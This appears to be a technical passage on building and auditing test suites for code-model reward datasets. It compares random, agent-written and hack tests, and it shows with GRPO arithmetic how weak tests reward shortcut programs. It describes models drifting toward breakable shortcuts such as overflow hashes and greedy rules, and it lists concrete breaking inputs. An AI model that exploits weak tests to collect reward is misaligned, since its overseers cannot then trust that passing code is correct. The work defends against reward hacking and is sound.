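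Neither approach works for a problem that nobody has solved yet, because both need accepted programs. The designer then has to rely on a brute-force solution, which can confirm the expected output only for small inputs.

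## Measuring what targeted tests catch that random tests miss

Random tests practically never expose some mistakes, such as colliding hashes, but that doesn't show how much targeted tests add for ordinary wrong programs. In the largest controlled comparison, by Xie and colleagues, up to 50 random tests per problem caught 83 per cent of the wrong programs, while up to 50 tests written by a coding agent caught 92 to 93 per cent.

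### What makes a comparison fair

For a fair comparison, the targeted and random suites must have the same number of legal inputs. A larger suite tends to catch more wrong programs whatever it contains, and illegal inputs can inflate the TNR. Both suites must also be run on the same wrong programs, because catching 90 per cent of beginners' mistakes may be easier than catching 60 per cent of the mistakes that went undetected in a contest.

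The third condition is that nobody used those programs to build the tests. Otherwise a suite could get a perfect score by including one counterexample for each program and still miss a program with a new mistake.

The number of inputs is only a rough measure of a suite's size. Yang and colleagues found that 439 of the 500 Codeforces problems in their benchmark put several cases into one input, so a single "test" may contain thousands of small ones. Tests can also be redundant. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) randomly removed 60 per cent of the official tests for 500 AtCoder problems, and the share of accepted programs that were correct fell by only 0.63 per cent. It fell by 5.94 per cent when they did the same with their own generated tests, which averaged 39 per problem over the whole dataset.

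Two test suites of the same size can also take different amounts of time to generate. The agents in the study by Xie and colleagues typically spent between 6 and 23 minutes on a problem, and a random generator could produce a huge number of tests in that time. For a stored suite, it is still better to compare by number of tests, because every later submission has to run them.

### What random tests find on their own

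Random tests can expose mistakes that a contest site's own tests miss. *Who Judges the Judge* (Liu et al., 2023) ran randomly generated tests on 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 AtCoder problems and found that 43.4 per cent of the problems had accepted solutions that were wrong. Members of the same group later published TrickyBugs, a dataset of 3,043 programs with such mistakes.

The 43.4 per cent is a share of problems, and the share of accepted solutions that are wrong may be tiny. Each problem had about 577 accepted solutions on average, so if mistakes were spread evenly, one wrong solution in 1,000 would be enough to produce this result. Liu and colleagues settled disputed outputs by majority vote, without the further checks described in the previous section, so some of their findings may be mistaken.

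Random changes to existing inputs can greatly improve a weak suite. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes mutating existing tests to make up to 200 new ones per problem. Together with filtering, this lowered the estimated rate of false positives, meaning wrong programs that passed, from 62 to 4 per cent. But on a significant number of problems, the new tests still accepted programs that gave correct answers but ran too slowly.

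Random tests do much worse on programs that have already survived many tests. For REFUTE, Sinha and colleagues had a language model write each random generator from the problem statement alone. These generators broke 58 of the 403 candidate programs (14 per cent) within a minute. The researchers had chosen programs that hackers had broken or that had failed late in the official suite, so this rate is not typical. The median program in the finished benchmark had passed 17 tests before it failed.

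### Random, official and agent-written tests on the same programs

Xie and colleagues tested 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, across 106 problems, using the official test suites, random tests and tests from five coding agents. The random generator and each agent could supply up to 50 inputs per problem, while the official suites kept their original size. The official suites caught 93.6 per cent of the programs, the weakest agent's tests caught 91.9 per cent, and the random tests caught 82.7 per cent. The random tests missed about 4,600 programs, more than twice as many as any agent's tests did.

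The sample favours the official suites, because it includes only programs that AtCoder had once rejected. The suites score below 100 per cent mainly because Xie and colleagues counted only wrong answers and crashes as failures. Of the 1,696 programs that the suites "missed", 1,542 exceeded the time limit. The gap of 1.7 points therefore applies to faulty logic, and the comparison doesn't show how well agents catch slow programs.

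Neither problem explains the gap between agents and random tests. Illegal inputs don't explain it either, since they made up 1.7 per cent of the random tests and 0.1 to 3.8 per cent of each agent's tests.

Random tests also broke some programs that no agent broke. In the unchecked results for accepted submissions, 4,013 programs failed on at least one suite, and the five agents together broke 96.4 per cent of these. Another 41 failed only on the official suites, which leaves about 100 that failed on random tests but not on any agent's tests. Many of these failures may be false, because only 906 of the agents' findings passed the later checks.

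### Why random tests start well and then flatten

In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues measured how the number of wrong programs caught grows with each added input. They used 24 problems from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, with known wrong programs written by people, and allowed 20 inputs per suite. On average, the first random input caught 65 per cent of the wrong programs that all the random inputs eventually caught. An agent's first input caught only 32 per cent of the agent's final total, and fewer programs than the first random input.

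From the sixth input on, the order reversed, and each further agent test caught another 2.6 per cent of the wrong programs, compared with 0.4 per cent for each further random test. After 20 inputs, the agent's tests had caught 84 per cent.

A mixture of high and low failure densities produces this kind of curve. Suppose 60 per cent of the wrong programs for a problem fail on nine random inputs out of ten, and the other 40 per cent fail on one in a thousand. The first random test catches 54 per cent of all the programs and the second brings the total to 59 per cent, but after 20 tests the total is only 61 per cent. Most of the programs that fail the later tests had already failed one of the first two.

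An agent that aims each test at a different mistake catches fewer wrong programs with its first test than random testing does, but its later tests keep catching new ones. Packing many cases into one input probably also helps the first random test. A designer who can use only one or two inputs may therefore do better with large random ones, but this advantage disappears well before the suite reaches 20 inputs.

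### The comparison on new Codeforces problems

The agents' language models may have seen discussions of the old AtCoder problems during training. To rule this out, Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison on 41 Codeforces problems published between March and June 2026, after the training data of the agent's model ended. Language models had made 1,964 attempts at these problems, of which 596 compiled and passed the public sample tests. Of those 596 programs, 63 were wrong.

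One agent, Claude Code, was compared with four other methods. The mutation method is a reconstruction of the one used for AlphaCode, and the EvalPlus-style method also mutates inputs but adds boundary values. The table shows the average share of the 63 programs caught by a given number of legal inputs.

| Method | 1 input | 5 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22.3% | 57.0% | 85.3% | 95.2% |
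| *CodeContests+* method | 20.5% | 53.1% | 72.5% | 80.9% |
| EvalPlus-style | 12.3% | 37.7% | 62.5% | 71.1% |
| Mutation of samples | 7.5% | 24.6% | 40.3% | 50.5% |
| Random | 17.5% | 26.5% | 37.7% | 45.3% |

Random tests again level off early, but this time they don't lead at the first input. One likely reason is that the sample tests had already removed the programs that fail on almost any input. Some random generators also produced no legal input for a problem, which lowers the average for random tests.

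With only 63 programs, small differences between methods may be due to chance. At 50 inputs, the agent's lead over the *CodeContests+* method is 14.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.8 to 33.1. At 20 inputs, the interval includes zero. The percentages are also too high for every method, because they leave out wrong programs that no method broke.

Each of the 63 programs failed on at least one input from one of the other four methods, so combining those methods would have caught every program the agent caught. The agent's advantage was that it caught 60 of the 63 with at most 50 inputs per problem.

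How the agent works seems to matter as well as which model it uses. In a further test on 19 of the problems, a model that wrote its whole suite in one go caught 66.5 per cent of the wrong programs with 50 inputs, while an agent using the same model caught 90.3 per cent. Mixing inputs from four one-off attempts caught 79.0 per cent, which is no longer clearly worse than the agent's result, so part of the agent's gain comes from variety. Inputs of maximum size made up about half of the one-off suites but only 18 per cent of the agent's, so larger inputs don't explain the gain.

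### Aiming at likely mistakes without seeing the program

None of these agents saw the programs they broke, so the results measure the value of targeting mistakes that people and models are likely to make. They don't show what an attacker gains by reading a particular program.

According to its records, Codex, one of the five agents, wrote its own wrong solutions to all 106 AtCoder problems to try its inputs on. On 103 of the problems, it ran a wrong solution against the correct one to find an input where their outputs differed. Using wrong solutions may not be essential, because when Xie and colleagues withheld them in the 24-problem experiment, each later test still added 2.5 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent when they were available. Most of the benefit seems to come from working out in advance where a solution could go wrong.

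Reading the code should matter most for mistakes that a general test suite misses. The hacking results of Deng and colleagues point in this direction. The site's standard tests catch all of the Easy programs in UOJ-Bench and none of the Hard ones. GPT-5.5, which could read the code, broke both groups at almost the same rate, 78.7 per cent for Easy and 77.0 per cent for Hard.

Weaker attackers did worse on the Hard programs than on the Easy ones. Arbiter, for example, broke 61.5 per cent of the Easy programs and 50.7 per cent of the Hard ones. Neither study measures how much reading the code helps, because neither runs a blind suite and a code-reading attacker on the same programs with the same number of inputs.

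### Adding hacking tests to a regular suite

He and colleagues also built their tests without seeing the programs under test. Their dataset, HardTests, has 26,600 problems and four types of test input:

- *Direct*: a language model writes ten small inputs.
- *Random*: the model writes a generator that draws from the legal range, and the system runs it 20 times.
- *By output*: if the answers fall into categories such as "yes" and "no", the model writes a generator for each category, and these replace the random generator.
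- *Hacking*: the model describes several wrong or slow solutions, works out when each would fail, and writes a generator for each such case.

According to the instructions, hacking tests should be inputs that the random generators would almost never produce, and inputs that are merely as large as possible do not count.

He and colleagues measured precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, to see what each type of test adds. If the suite served as an all-or-nothing reward, precision would be the share of rewards that went to correct programs. They tested programs written by three language models on 1,253 problems and programs written by people on 800. The table gives averages over four levels of difficulty, and the second type includes the tests by output.

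| Author of the programs | Direct only | With random tests | With hacking tests too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.4% | 64.7% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53.1% | 73.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| People | 62.7% | 76.8% | 79.1% |

Hacking tests raised precision for every group, and the TPR fell by less than one point each time. Random tests raised precision more, but they were added first and could catch the easy mistakes. The suites also grew at each step, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better tests from that of more tests. A fair control would have added the same number of extra random tests instead. Judging by the flat curves above, those would probably have raised precision much less.

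The 7B model's gain of 14.5 points came mostly from Codeforces problems at the second level of difficulty. Precision at that level rose from 53 to 95 per cent, which accounts for 10.4 of the 14.5 points, while precision on AtCoder problems of the same level stayed at about 98 per cent. Because each model wrote ten programs per problem, a few problems on which the 7B model repeated the same mistake could have caused the rise.

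The sampling may also have enlarged the effect. To get official verdicts for the Codeforces programs, He and colleagues submitted half of those on which the compared test suites disagreed, but only 5 per cent of those on which all the suites agreed. They describe no correction for this, so disputed programs have more weight in the results than they would have in training.

Hacking tests added only about two points for programs written by GPT-4o and by people. He et al. attribute the larger differences for weaker programmers to slow solutions. Thirty per cent of the wrong programs written by language models exceeded the time limit, compared with 15 per cent of those written by people.

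A smaller experiment used ten small edge cases and one input of maximum size, none of them random. On 165 AtCoder problems, this suite accepted 18 per cent of the wrong programs. AceCoder, a rival method in which a model writes the inputs and outputs directly, accepted 32 per cent. The single large test may explain much of the difference, because AceCoder's tests tend to be small.

### Hacks scored on their own targets

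The largest reported gain comes from *CodeHacker*. On 1,000 problems that need a special checker, its hacks raised the TNR of *CodeContests+* from 84.04 to 96.05 per cent, while the TPR fell from 96.62 to 96.38 per cent. On 1,000 ordinary problems the TNR rose from 85.72 to 96.31 per cent.

This comparison breaks the third condition of a fair test. The system targeted submissions that had passed the old tests but failed the official ones. The TNR is measured on the same collection of submissions, so these targets were exactly the programs that had kept it below 100 per cent. Every successful hack therefore raised the TNR by definition, even if it could never break another program. *CodeHacker* describes no separate group of submissions for measuring the TNR.

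The hack success rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from hacks breaking the programs they targeted. On the problems with special checkers, the old suite accepted 15.96 per cent of the wrong programs. The best model in the study broke 64.83 per cent of its targets. If it had attacked all the wrong programs the old suite had accepted at that rate, and each hack had broken only its own target, the TNR would still have risen by 10.3 points, to 94.4 per cent. The actual rise was 12.0 points. The remaining 1.7 points could come from hacks that also broke other programs, or from combining the hacks of several models.

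An experimenter could divide the wrong submissions to each problem into two halves, write hacks against one half and measure the true negative rate (TNR) on the other. Near-copies of the same program would have to go into the same half.

Results on new programs written by language models provide some evidence that the hacks also catch mistakes they were not built for. Adding the hacks lowered DeepSeek V3.2's success rate with reasoning from 83.3 to 81.6 per cent, so about 2 per cent of the programs that had passed now failed. For Qwen3-32B without reasoning, the rate fell from 51.0 to 47.5 per cent, or about 7 per cent of its accepted programs. This assumes that the hacks were the stored ones and not new attacks on each program.

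The comparison of datasets in *CodeHacker* also shows that a suite can include tests labelled as hacks and still not be strict. On the ordinary problems, HardTests had a TNR of 79.25 per cent despite its hacking tests, while TACO, an older dataset with tests written by a language model, reached 83.70 per cent. He and colleagues, who built HardTests, also found higher precision with TACO on programs by people (81.5 per cent, against 79.1 per cent with HardTests), though TACO rejected 19 per cent of the correct programs. On programs by the two Qwen models, however, HardTests clearly beat TACO, so a suite's strength against human mistakes is a poor guide to its strength against a model's mistakes.

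### Which faults need a targeted test

Random tests are enough to catch a program that is slow on every large input. One AtCoder task asks for the sum of the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote a program that went through the pairs one by one, which takes 20 billion steps for the longest lists. In the tests by He and colleagues, the program passed on small inputs but failed on random lists of random length.

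Random tests of full size can still miss a program that is slow only on inputs with a particular pattern. Another AtCoder task gives the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row and asks for the largest number of steps one can take to the right without going up. A program by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B counts the steps from every starting square separately. With random heights, a walk lasts less than one step on average, so the program makes only about 170,000 comparisons. If the heights always decrease, it makes 5 billion. The model that wrote the hacking tests tried decreasing, increasing and alternating heights, and the decreasing list made the program exceed the time limit.

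Some wrong programs fail on only one value, which a tester can predict from the problem statement. One Codeforces task is to decide whether a whole number from 1 to 100 is the sum of two positive even numbers. A program that answers "yes" for every even number is wrong only for 2. Twenty random tests miss this mistake 82 per cent of the time, but a tester who tries the smallest even number catches it with one test.

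Most of the mistakes that Codex's tests exposed in accepted AtCoder programs seem to be of this predictable kind. A language model sorted the 589 confirmed cases by type. The most common were missing special cases (97), wrong greedy methods (73), off-by-one errors (64) and integer overflows (62). The counts for each type are rough, because a second model chose the same type for only 43 per cent of a sample. Still, Codex found all 589 without seeing the programs, so none required a test designed around a particular program's code.

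An attacker has to read the code when the failing input depends on constants that the programmer chose, such as an unusual base and prime in a string hash. Such programs are rare. The anti-hash generator in *CodeHacker* broke every program it could attack, but it could attack only 0.4 per cent of the submissions. Leaving such attacks out of a fixed test suite therefore does little harm, unless the model in training starts to use the same constants repeatedly.

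## Checking whether a reward dataset contains such tests

Most of the public reward datasets compared here contain some targeted tests, but language models wrote them. No paper about these datasets reports using contestants' hacks. In the table, "long inputs" are inputs near the largest size a problem allows. A test suite needs them to catch slow programs.

| Dataset | Origin of the tests | Aimed at wrong programs? | Contestants' hacks? | Long inputs? |
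|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Crawled tests and random changes to them | No | None reported | Few |
| TACO | A language model writes the inputs directly | No | None reported | No |
| CodeContests+ | A model writes generators | At mistakes the model expects | None reported | Yes |
| HardTests | A model writes inputs and generators | At wrong programs the model imagines | None reported | Yes |
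| CodeContests-O | A model revises its generators after running known programs | At submissions that earlier versions missed | None reported | Yes |
| Klear-CodeTest | A model writes generators | Mainly at brute-force programs | None reported | Yes |
| open-r1 Codeforces | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| CodeContests++ | CodeContests+ with generated hacks | At particular submissions | None reported | Yes |

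### Where each dataset gets its tests

CodeContests, the dataset made for AlphaCode, has 13,610 problems. According to *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a program made new tests for the dataset from existing ones by flipping bits, adding to or subtracting from integers, and swapping or replacing letters. These changes barely change an input's length, so a short test never becomes a long one. He and colleagues report that 46 per cent of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests give correct answers but are too slow for human-written tests.

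Random changes can also easily make a test input invalid. If the first number in an input gives the length of a list, raising it by one makes the input invalid because the list is now one number short. *CodeContests+* found that only 67.1 per cent of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests were valid.

TACO has 26,433 problems and about 52 tests for each. The tests are small because a model writes them out directly.

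CodeContests+ keeps 11,690 of the CodeContests problems and replaces all their tests. For each problem, a language model lists mistakes that contestants might make, writes a test generator, and supplies about 20 commands that run it to produce inputs of different sizes and special shapes. Running each command with one to five random seeds gives between 25 and 98 tests per problem. The dataset lists the true positive rate and true negative rate for each problem, so a user can drop the problems with the worst tests.

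The hacking tests in HardTests target hypothetical programs that a model came up with. CodeContests-O targets real programs by showing GPT-5 which wrong submissions passed the previous version of the tests.

For Klear-CodeTest, a dataset of 27,965 problems, a model estimates how fast an accepted program is, works out which slower methods someone might try, and builds inputs to make them time out. Its instructions include examples such as chains and stars for tree problems, and numbers with as many divisors as possible for factor problems. Fu and colleagues keep an input if two accepted programs give the same output for it, instead of writing a validator. This check is weaker because two correct square-root programs might both print 0 for the illegal input −4.

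CodeContests++ adds the hacks from *CodeHacker* to CodeContests+. Experienced contestants inspected 600 of these hacks and found all of them valid.

The open-r1 Codeforces dataset is the least clear case. Fu and colleagues took problems from it, and He and colleagues mention it as a project on more reliable generated tests. Neither group explains where the dataset's tests come from or measures their TPR and TNR. A user should at least search the tests for the three dots that the Codeforces API leaves in shortened inputs.

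A search found no training set that directly uses *Codehacks* or official hack tests. Some of the crawled tests in CodeContests may have started as hacks, since Codeforces adds many successful hacks to its official suites, but none of the descriptions identifies any. Companies may also use hacks in private training sets. In 2025 Hort and Moonen called Codeforces an "unexploited resource" for such tests. One obstacle is that Codeforces displays hacks but forbids automated bulk copying from its pages, as *CodeHacker* points out, so a collector has to use the API.

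### Two sets of measurements

Each cell in the next table gives the TPR and then the TNR, as percentages. The first two columns come from *CodeHacker*, whose team built CodeContests++ and tested the datasets on 2,000 problems with C++ submissions. The last column comes from Cai and colleagues, who built CodeContests-O and used about 11 million submissions.

| Dataset | *CodeHacker*, ordinary problems | *CodeHacker*, special checker | Cai and colleagues |
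|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 98.96 / 76.33 | 84.73 / 77.69 | 85.18 / 81.52 |
| TACO | 96.46 / 83.70 | 82.67 / 85.48 | |
| HardTests | 98.33 / 79.25 | 86.56 / 75.37 | 68.06 / 89.17 |
| CodeContests+ | 96.02 / 85.72 | 96.62 / 84.04 | 83.84 / 89.35 |
| CodeContests-O | | | 89.37 / 90.89 |
| CodeContests++ | 95.86 / 96.31 | 96.38 / 96.05 | |

In the *CodeHacker* columns, the TNR is between 75 and 86 per cent for the four older datasets and about 96 per cent once the hacks are added. The 96 per cent figure is inflated because the team measured it on the submissions that the hacks targeted.

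*CodeHacker* also removed illegal tests before measuring, so its figures describe the suites without those tests. It removed 29 per cent of the tests in CodeContests, 18 per cent in TACO and 3 per cent in HardTests. *CodeContests+* ran the original CodeContests tests for 10,166 problems. For more than 4,000 of them, the tests rejected at least 90 per cent of the correct submissions because of illegal inputs and missing checkers.

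These results are hard to reconcile with the average TPR of 85 per cent that Cai and colleagues report for CodeContests. If 4,000 of 10,166 problems have a TPR of 10 per cent or less, the average over problems can't exceed 65 per cent. Differences in submissions and checkers may explain the gap. Cai and colleagues, for example, left out any supposedly correct submission that failed a public test.

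The results for HardTests differ even more. Its TPR is 98 or 87 per cent in *CodeHacker*, depending on the type of problem, but 68 per cent in the study by Cai and colleagues. The dataset's builders, He and colleagues, found that it accepted 93 per cent of the correct programs written by people. The low TPR in the last column comes with a much higher TNR, as one would expect if faulty tests or a wrong checker rejected good and bad programs alike. A suite with a test that no program can pass has a TNR of 100 per cent and a TPR of 0. A TNR is therefore useful only together with the TPR from the same measurement, and datasets should be compared only within one column.

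Cai and colleagues scored their tests on the same submissions they had used to revise them, so the fairest figures are those for the first version, which GPT-5 wrote before it was given any results. That version had a TPR of 86.04 per cent and a TNR of 89.42 per cent. Three rounds of revision raised the TNR by 1.5 points. The first version already did as well as the largest version of CodeContests+, which has 97 tests per problem by their count. Their finished dataset, CodeContests-O, has about 40.

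Their measurements also show that extra tests of the same kind can add little. Increasing the number of tests per problem in CodeContests+ from 62 to 97 caught another 0.5 per cent of the wrong submissions but rejected another 1.2 per cent of the correct ones.

Klear-CodeTest isn't in the table because Fu and colleagues tested it only on programs written by language models. They report a TPR of 91.4 per cent and a TNR of 87.8 per cent, but they counted a program as correct only if it passed the public tests, the generated CodeContests tests and their own tests. No program they counted as correct could fail any of these suites, so every TPR should be exactly 100 per cent. They must have calculated the published figures in some other way. They also counted a wrong program as correct if it passed all three suites, so the TNR doesn't measure gaps that the suites share.

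### Expert-written tests in AetherCode

*AetherCode* is an evaluation set with stricter tests than these training sets. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 456 problems from olympiads and university contests held between January 2024 and May 2025, and collected more than 30,000 human submissions. They first generated tests with the method from *CodeContests+*, but had people correct the validators. These tests accepted every correct submission and rejected 89.9 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 67 experienced contestants wrote tests targeting the wrong submissions until the suites rejected all of them.

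The final TNR of 100 per cent has the same weakness as the figure for CodeContests++, because the experts wrote the tests for the same programs used to score them. Some problems had as few as 20 wrong submissions. Wang and colleagues recognised that rejecting so few programs might not be enough, so they had a second team review the tests for every problem. Each member had at least three ICPC gold medals and two years of experience setting problems. This team added missing corner cases and wrote new wrong and slow programs to try against the tests. The designer of a reward dataset can do the same on a smaller scale.

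### How a high average hides a shortcut

In *CodeHacker*, about 0.4 per cent of the submissions used a string hash that the system could attack. At that rate, 10,000 wrong programs would include 40 of them. If a suite accepts all 40 and rejects 9,600 of the others, its true negative rate (TNR) is 96.0 per cent. Rejecting the 40 as well would raise it only to 96.4 per cent, so it is hard to tell from the TNR whether the suite contains any anti-hash tests.

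Training can make a rare shortcut common. Suppose a model uses a breakable hash in 1 per cent of its attempts at a string problem and a safe but difficult method in the other 99 per cent. The hash always passes, while the safe method passes only one time in ten because the model often gets it wrong. If each method's share of attempts equalled its share of the rewards in the previous round, the share of hashing programs would grow from 1 to 9, 50 and 91 per cent in three rounds. Real training updates are usually smaller, but they also shift the model towards the hash. The suite's TNR on a fixed collection of old submissions would stay the same.

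Tests that do well on average can also be weak against a whole type of failure, such as slow programs. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, models had more difficulty breaking slow programs than programs that gave wrong answers.

This matters when the collection contains human programs and the suite will judge a model's programs. According to He and colleagues, slow programs are about twice as common among models' wrong programs as among people's. Wang and colleagues found that wrong answers caused 70 to 80 per cent of failures for most models, but only about half for the Claude models. Most of the other failed Claude programs exceeded the time limit, because on hard problems these models tended to choose correct algorithms that were too slow.

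Suppose a suite catches 95 per cent of programs with wrong answers and 60 per cent of slow ones. With the same tests, its TNR is almost 90 per cent if 15 per cent of the incorrect programs are slow, 84.5 per cent if 30 per cent are, and 77.5 per cent if half are.

A stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to catch. Fu and colleagues report that the generated CodeContests tests rejected 89 per cent of the wrong programs by a small model with 7 billion parameters, but only 79 per cent of those by DeepSeek-R1. The labels are doubtful, as explained above, but a lower rate for the stronger model is plausible because it makes fewer of the mistakes that almost any test exposes.

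### An audit of a test suite

A designer can measure these gaps directly with a few hundred wrong programs:

1. Inspect the tests. Run a validator on every input, search for three dots, and compare the largest input with the largest size that the problem allows. Make sure that problems with several right answers have a checker. About a quarter of the problems in HardTests need more than a simple comparison of texts.
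2. Collect wrong programs. Take some from people and some from the model that will be trained, and keep only one from each group of near-copies. Leave out any program that somebody used to build the tests. For CodeContests-O and CodeContests++, this rules out much of the public collection.
3. Confirm that each program is wrong by finding a legal input on which it fails on the grader's own machine. An old verdict isn't enough, especially for slow programs.
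4. Write planted shortcuts, each with a correct twin that differs only in the faulty part.
5. Run all the programs with the same compiler, time limits and checkers as in training. Count how many wrong programs pass, separately for each type of mistake.

The table suggests four planted shortcuts based on the earlier sections.

| Planted shortcut | Task | Input that breaks it | Correct twin |
|---|---|---|---|
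| String hash with overflow at 2^64 | Compare pieces of a long text | The 1,024-letter Thue–Morse string followed by its complement | A random base and the prime 2^61 − 1 |
| Greedy rule | Pay an amount with the fewest coins, with the coins given in the input | Coins 1, 3 and 4, amount 6 | A program that computes the best payment for every smaller amount first |
| Fixed seed | Decide whether every value occurs an even number of times | Up to 65 different values whose random numbers have an XOR of 0 | A seed drawn at run time |
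| Slow container | Count the distinct values among 200,000 numbers | Multiples of a prime from the compiler's list | The same hash table with scrambled keys |

The fixed-seed program and its twin should get their random numbers from splitmix64, because Sugar_fan's input would break both if they used raw outputs from mt19937_64.

If the planted program and its twin both pass, the suite misses the shortcut. If both fail, the cause may be an illegal test, a wrong expected output or a time limit that is too strict, so the planted program's failure doesn't show that the suite can catch the shortcut.

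The fixed-seed program will almost certainly pass the suite, but this needs a new test only if the model often uses the same seed in the same way. An overflow hash that passes is more serious, and one short test will catch it.

A single planted program isn't enough to check whether tests catch wrong greedy rules. Largest-first coin change is easy to catch if the tests vary the coin denominations, but a suite that catches it may still miss other greedy rules. The model's own failed attempts are a good source of more programs to plant.

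### What it proves if no wrong program passes

Suppose the suite rejects all 300 wrong programs it is tried on. If the true pass rate were 1 per cent, the chance that none of the 300 passed would be 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent. The designer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the pass rate is below about 1 per cent. For n programs the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The same formula bounds the failure rate of a program that passes n random tests.

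| Wrong programs tested, none of which pass | 95 per cent upper bound on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If three of the 300 pass, the estimate is 1 per cent and the upper bound rises to about 2.6 per cent.

Xie and colleagues used a similar bound when they had people check a sample of their findings. None of the 202 findings in the main part of the sample was found to be false, which gave them an upper bound of 1.87 per cent on the share of false findings. The formula above would give 1.5 per cent. Their bound is higher because it is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which leaves only a 2.5 per cent chance of error on each side.

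The bound assumes that the programs are independent, but programs for the same problem rarely are, because they face the same tests and often contain the same mistake. Three hundred programs for ten problems may therefore provide little more evidence than ten programs, for which the bound is 26 per cent. It is better to take one program from each of 300 problems.

The bound also applies only to mistakes like those in the sample. If the 300 programs include ten with string hashes, the bound for string hashes is again 26 per cent, though the overall bound is 1 per cent. If they include none, the audit provides no evidence about string hashes. The planted programs only partly fill this gap. They show whether the suite catches a particular shortcut on a particular problem, but because the designer chose them deliberately, they can't be used to estimate how often the model's wrong programs will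 pass.

On hard problems, a 1 per cent pass rate for wrong programs can be too high. If only 20 of a model's 1,000 programs are correct, about 10 of the 980 wrong ones would pass and receive about a third of the rewards. Lowering the upper bound on this pass rate to 0.1 per cent requires testing about 3,000 wrong programs and finding that none pass.

When a wrong program passes the suite, the designer can add the input from the third step that breaks it. The repaired suite will reject the old programs, so the next audit needs new ones.

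## Putting hacks into the reward

Most current methods for training code models compare each program's reward with those of the model's other programs for the same problem. A hack that breaks a popular shortcut therefore also changes how strongly training favours the correct programs. In four of the five experiments described here, models trained on stronger tests scored two to three percentage points higher than models trained on weaker ones. None of the five experiments fully separates the effect of targeted tests from the effects of other changes.

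### One hack in a group of eight programs

Suppose a model writes eight programs for a coin-change problem. One is correct, three use the greedy shortcut, and four fail on most inputs. The tests use only familiar currencies, so the correct program and the three greedy ones pass and get a reward of 1. The other four get 0.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method in most of these experiments, turns each reward r into an advantage A, which determines how strongly the update favours or discourages that program. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula given by Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, is

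A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

with the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Four ones and four zeros have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so every program that passes gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1. Three quarters of the encouragement goes to greedy programs.

Now the designer adds one hack, the coins 1, 3 and 4 with the amount 6. Only the correct program still gets a reward of 1. The mean reward falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 · 0.875), or 0.331. The correct program's advantage is now (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65, and the other seven get (0 − 0.125)/0.331 = −0.38. The update discourages the greedy programs, and it favours the correct one more than twice as strongly as before.

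Partial credit can cancel this effect. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* uses a stepwise reward of 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the share of tests passed. The table assumes 100 weak tests plus the hack, and that each of the four bad programs passes half the tests.

| Program | Weak tests, all-or-nothing | With hack, all-or-nothing | With hack, linear | With hack, stepwise |
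|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.00 | +2.65 | +1.03 | +2.64 |
| Each greedy program | +1.00 | −0.38 | +0.99 | −0.30 |
| Each bad program | −1.00 | −0.38 | −1.00 | −0.44 |

The linear reward makes the hack almost useless, while the stepwise reward preserves most of its effect.

This changes if the group has no correct program. With three greedy programs and five bad ones, each greedy program gets +1.29 under the weak tests. After the hack is added, all eight fail, and the all-or-nothing reward produces no update. But under either form of partial credit, the greedy programs still pass more tests than the bad ones, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even a tiny difference. If the five bad programs all pass half of the tests, each greedy program gets the same +1.29 as before the hack. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, would reduce this to about +0.03 with the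 stepwise reward.

Such groups are fairly common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small models on easy programming exercises and looked at the groups in which at least one program passed the weak tests. In 12 to 14 per cent of these groups, all the programs that passed the weak tests failed a stricter suite.

### Small gains on contest problems

*CodeHacker* trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, once on CodeContests+ and once on the version with hacks. Both runs used an all-or-nothing reward, eight programs per problem and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which all rewards are equal. The paper tested the resulting models on the 287 AtCoder problems in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. The training problems came from Codeforces, so the model could not have seen the test problems during this training.

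*CodeHacker* reports percentages, which correspond to whole numbers of problems if 67 are easy, 68 medium and 152 hard:

| Problems solved | Untrained | CodeContests+ | With hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, one attempt | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| Medium, one attempt | 43 | 40 | 45 |
| Hard, one attempt | 18 | 23 | 26 |
| All, one attempt | 122 | 126 | 134 |
| All, five attempts | 153 | 157 | 163 |

On hard problems, the rise from 15.13 to 17.11 per cent is a difference of three problems. Across all levels, the model trained with hacks solved eight more problems with one attempt and six more with five attempts. Suppose 20 problems were solved by only one of the two trained models. An eight-problem lead would then be a 14 to 6 split, and 20 flips of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. The model trained with hacks did better in every comparison, but with only one training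 run on each dataset, the gains could be due to luck.

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B. They used GRPO on about 5,000 problems that appear in both HardTests and TACO and changed only the tests. They then evaluated the best version from the first 100 training steps on 105 LiveCodeBench problems:

| Tests used in training | Average success per attempt | Solved at least once in ten attempts |
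|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| TACO | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| HardTests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

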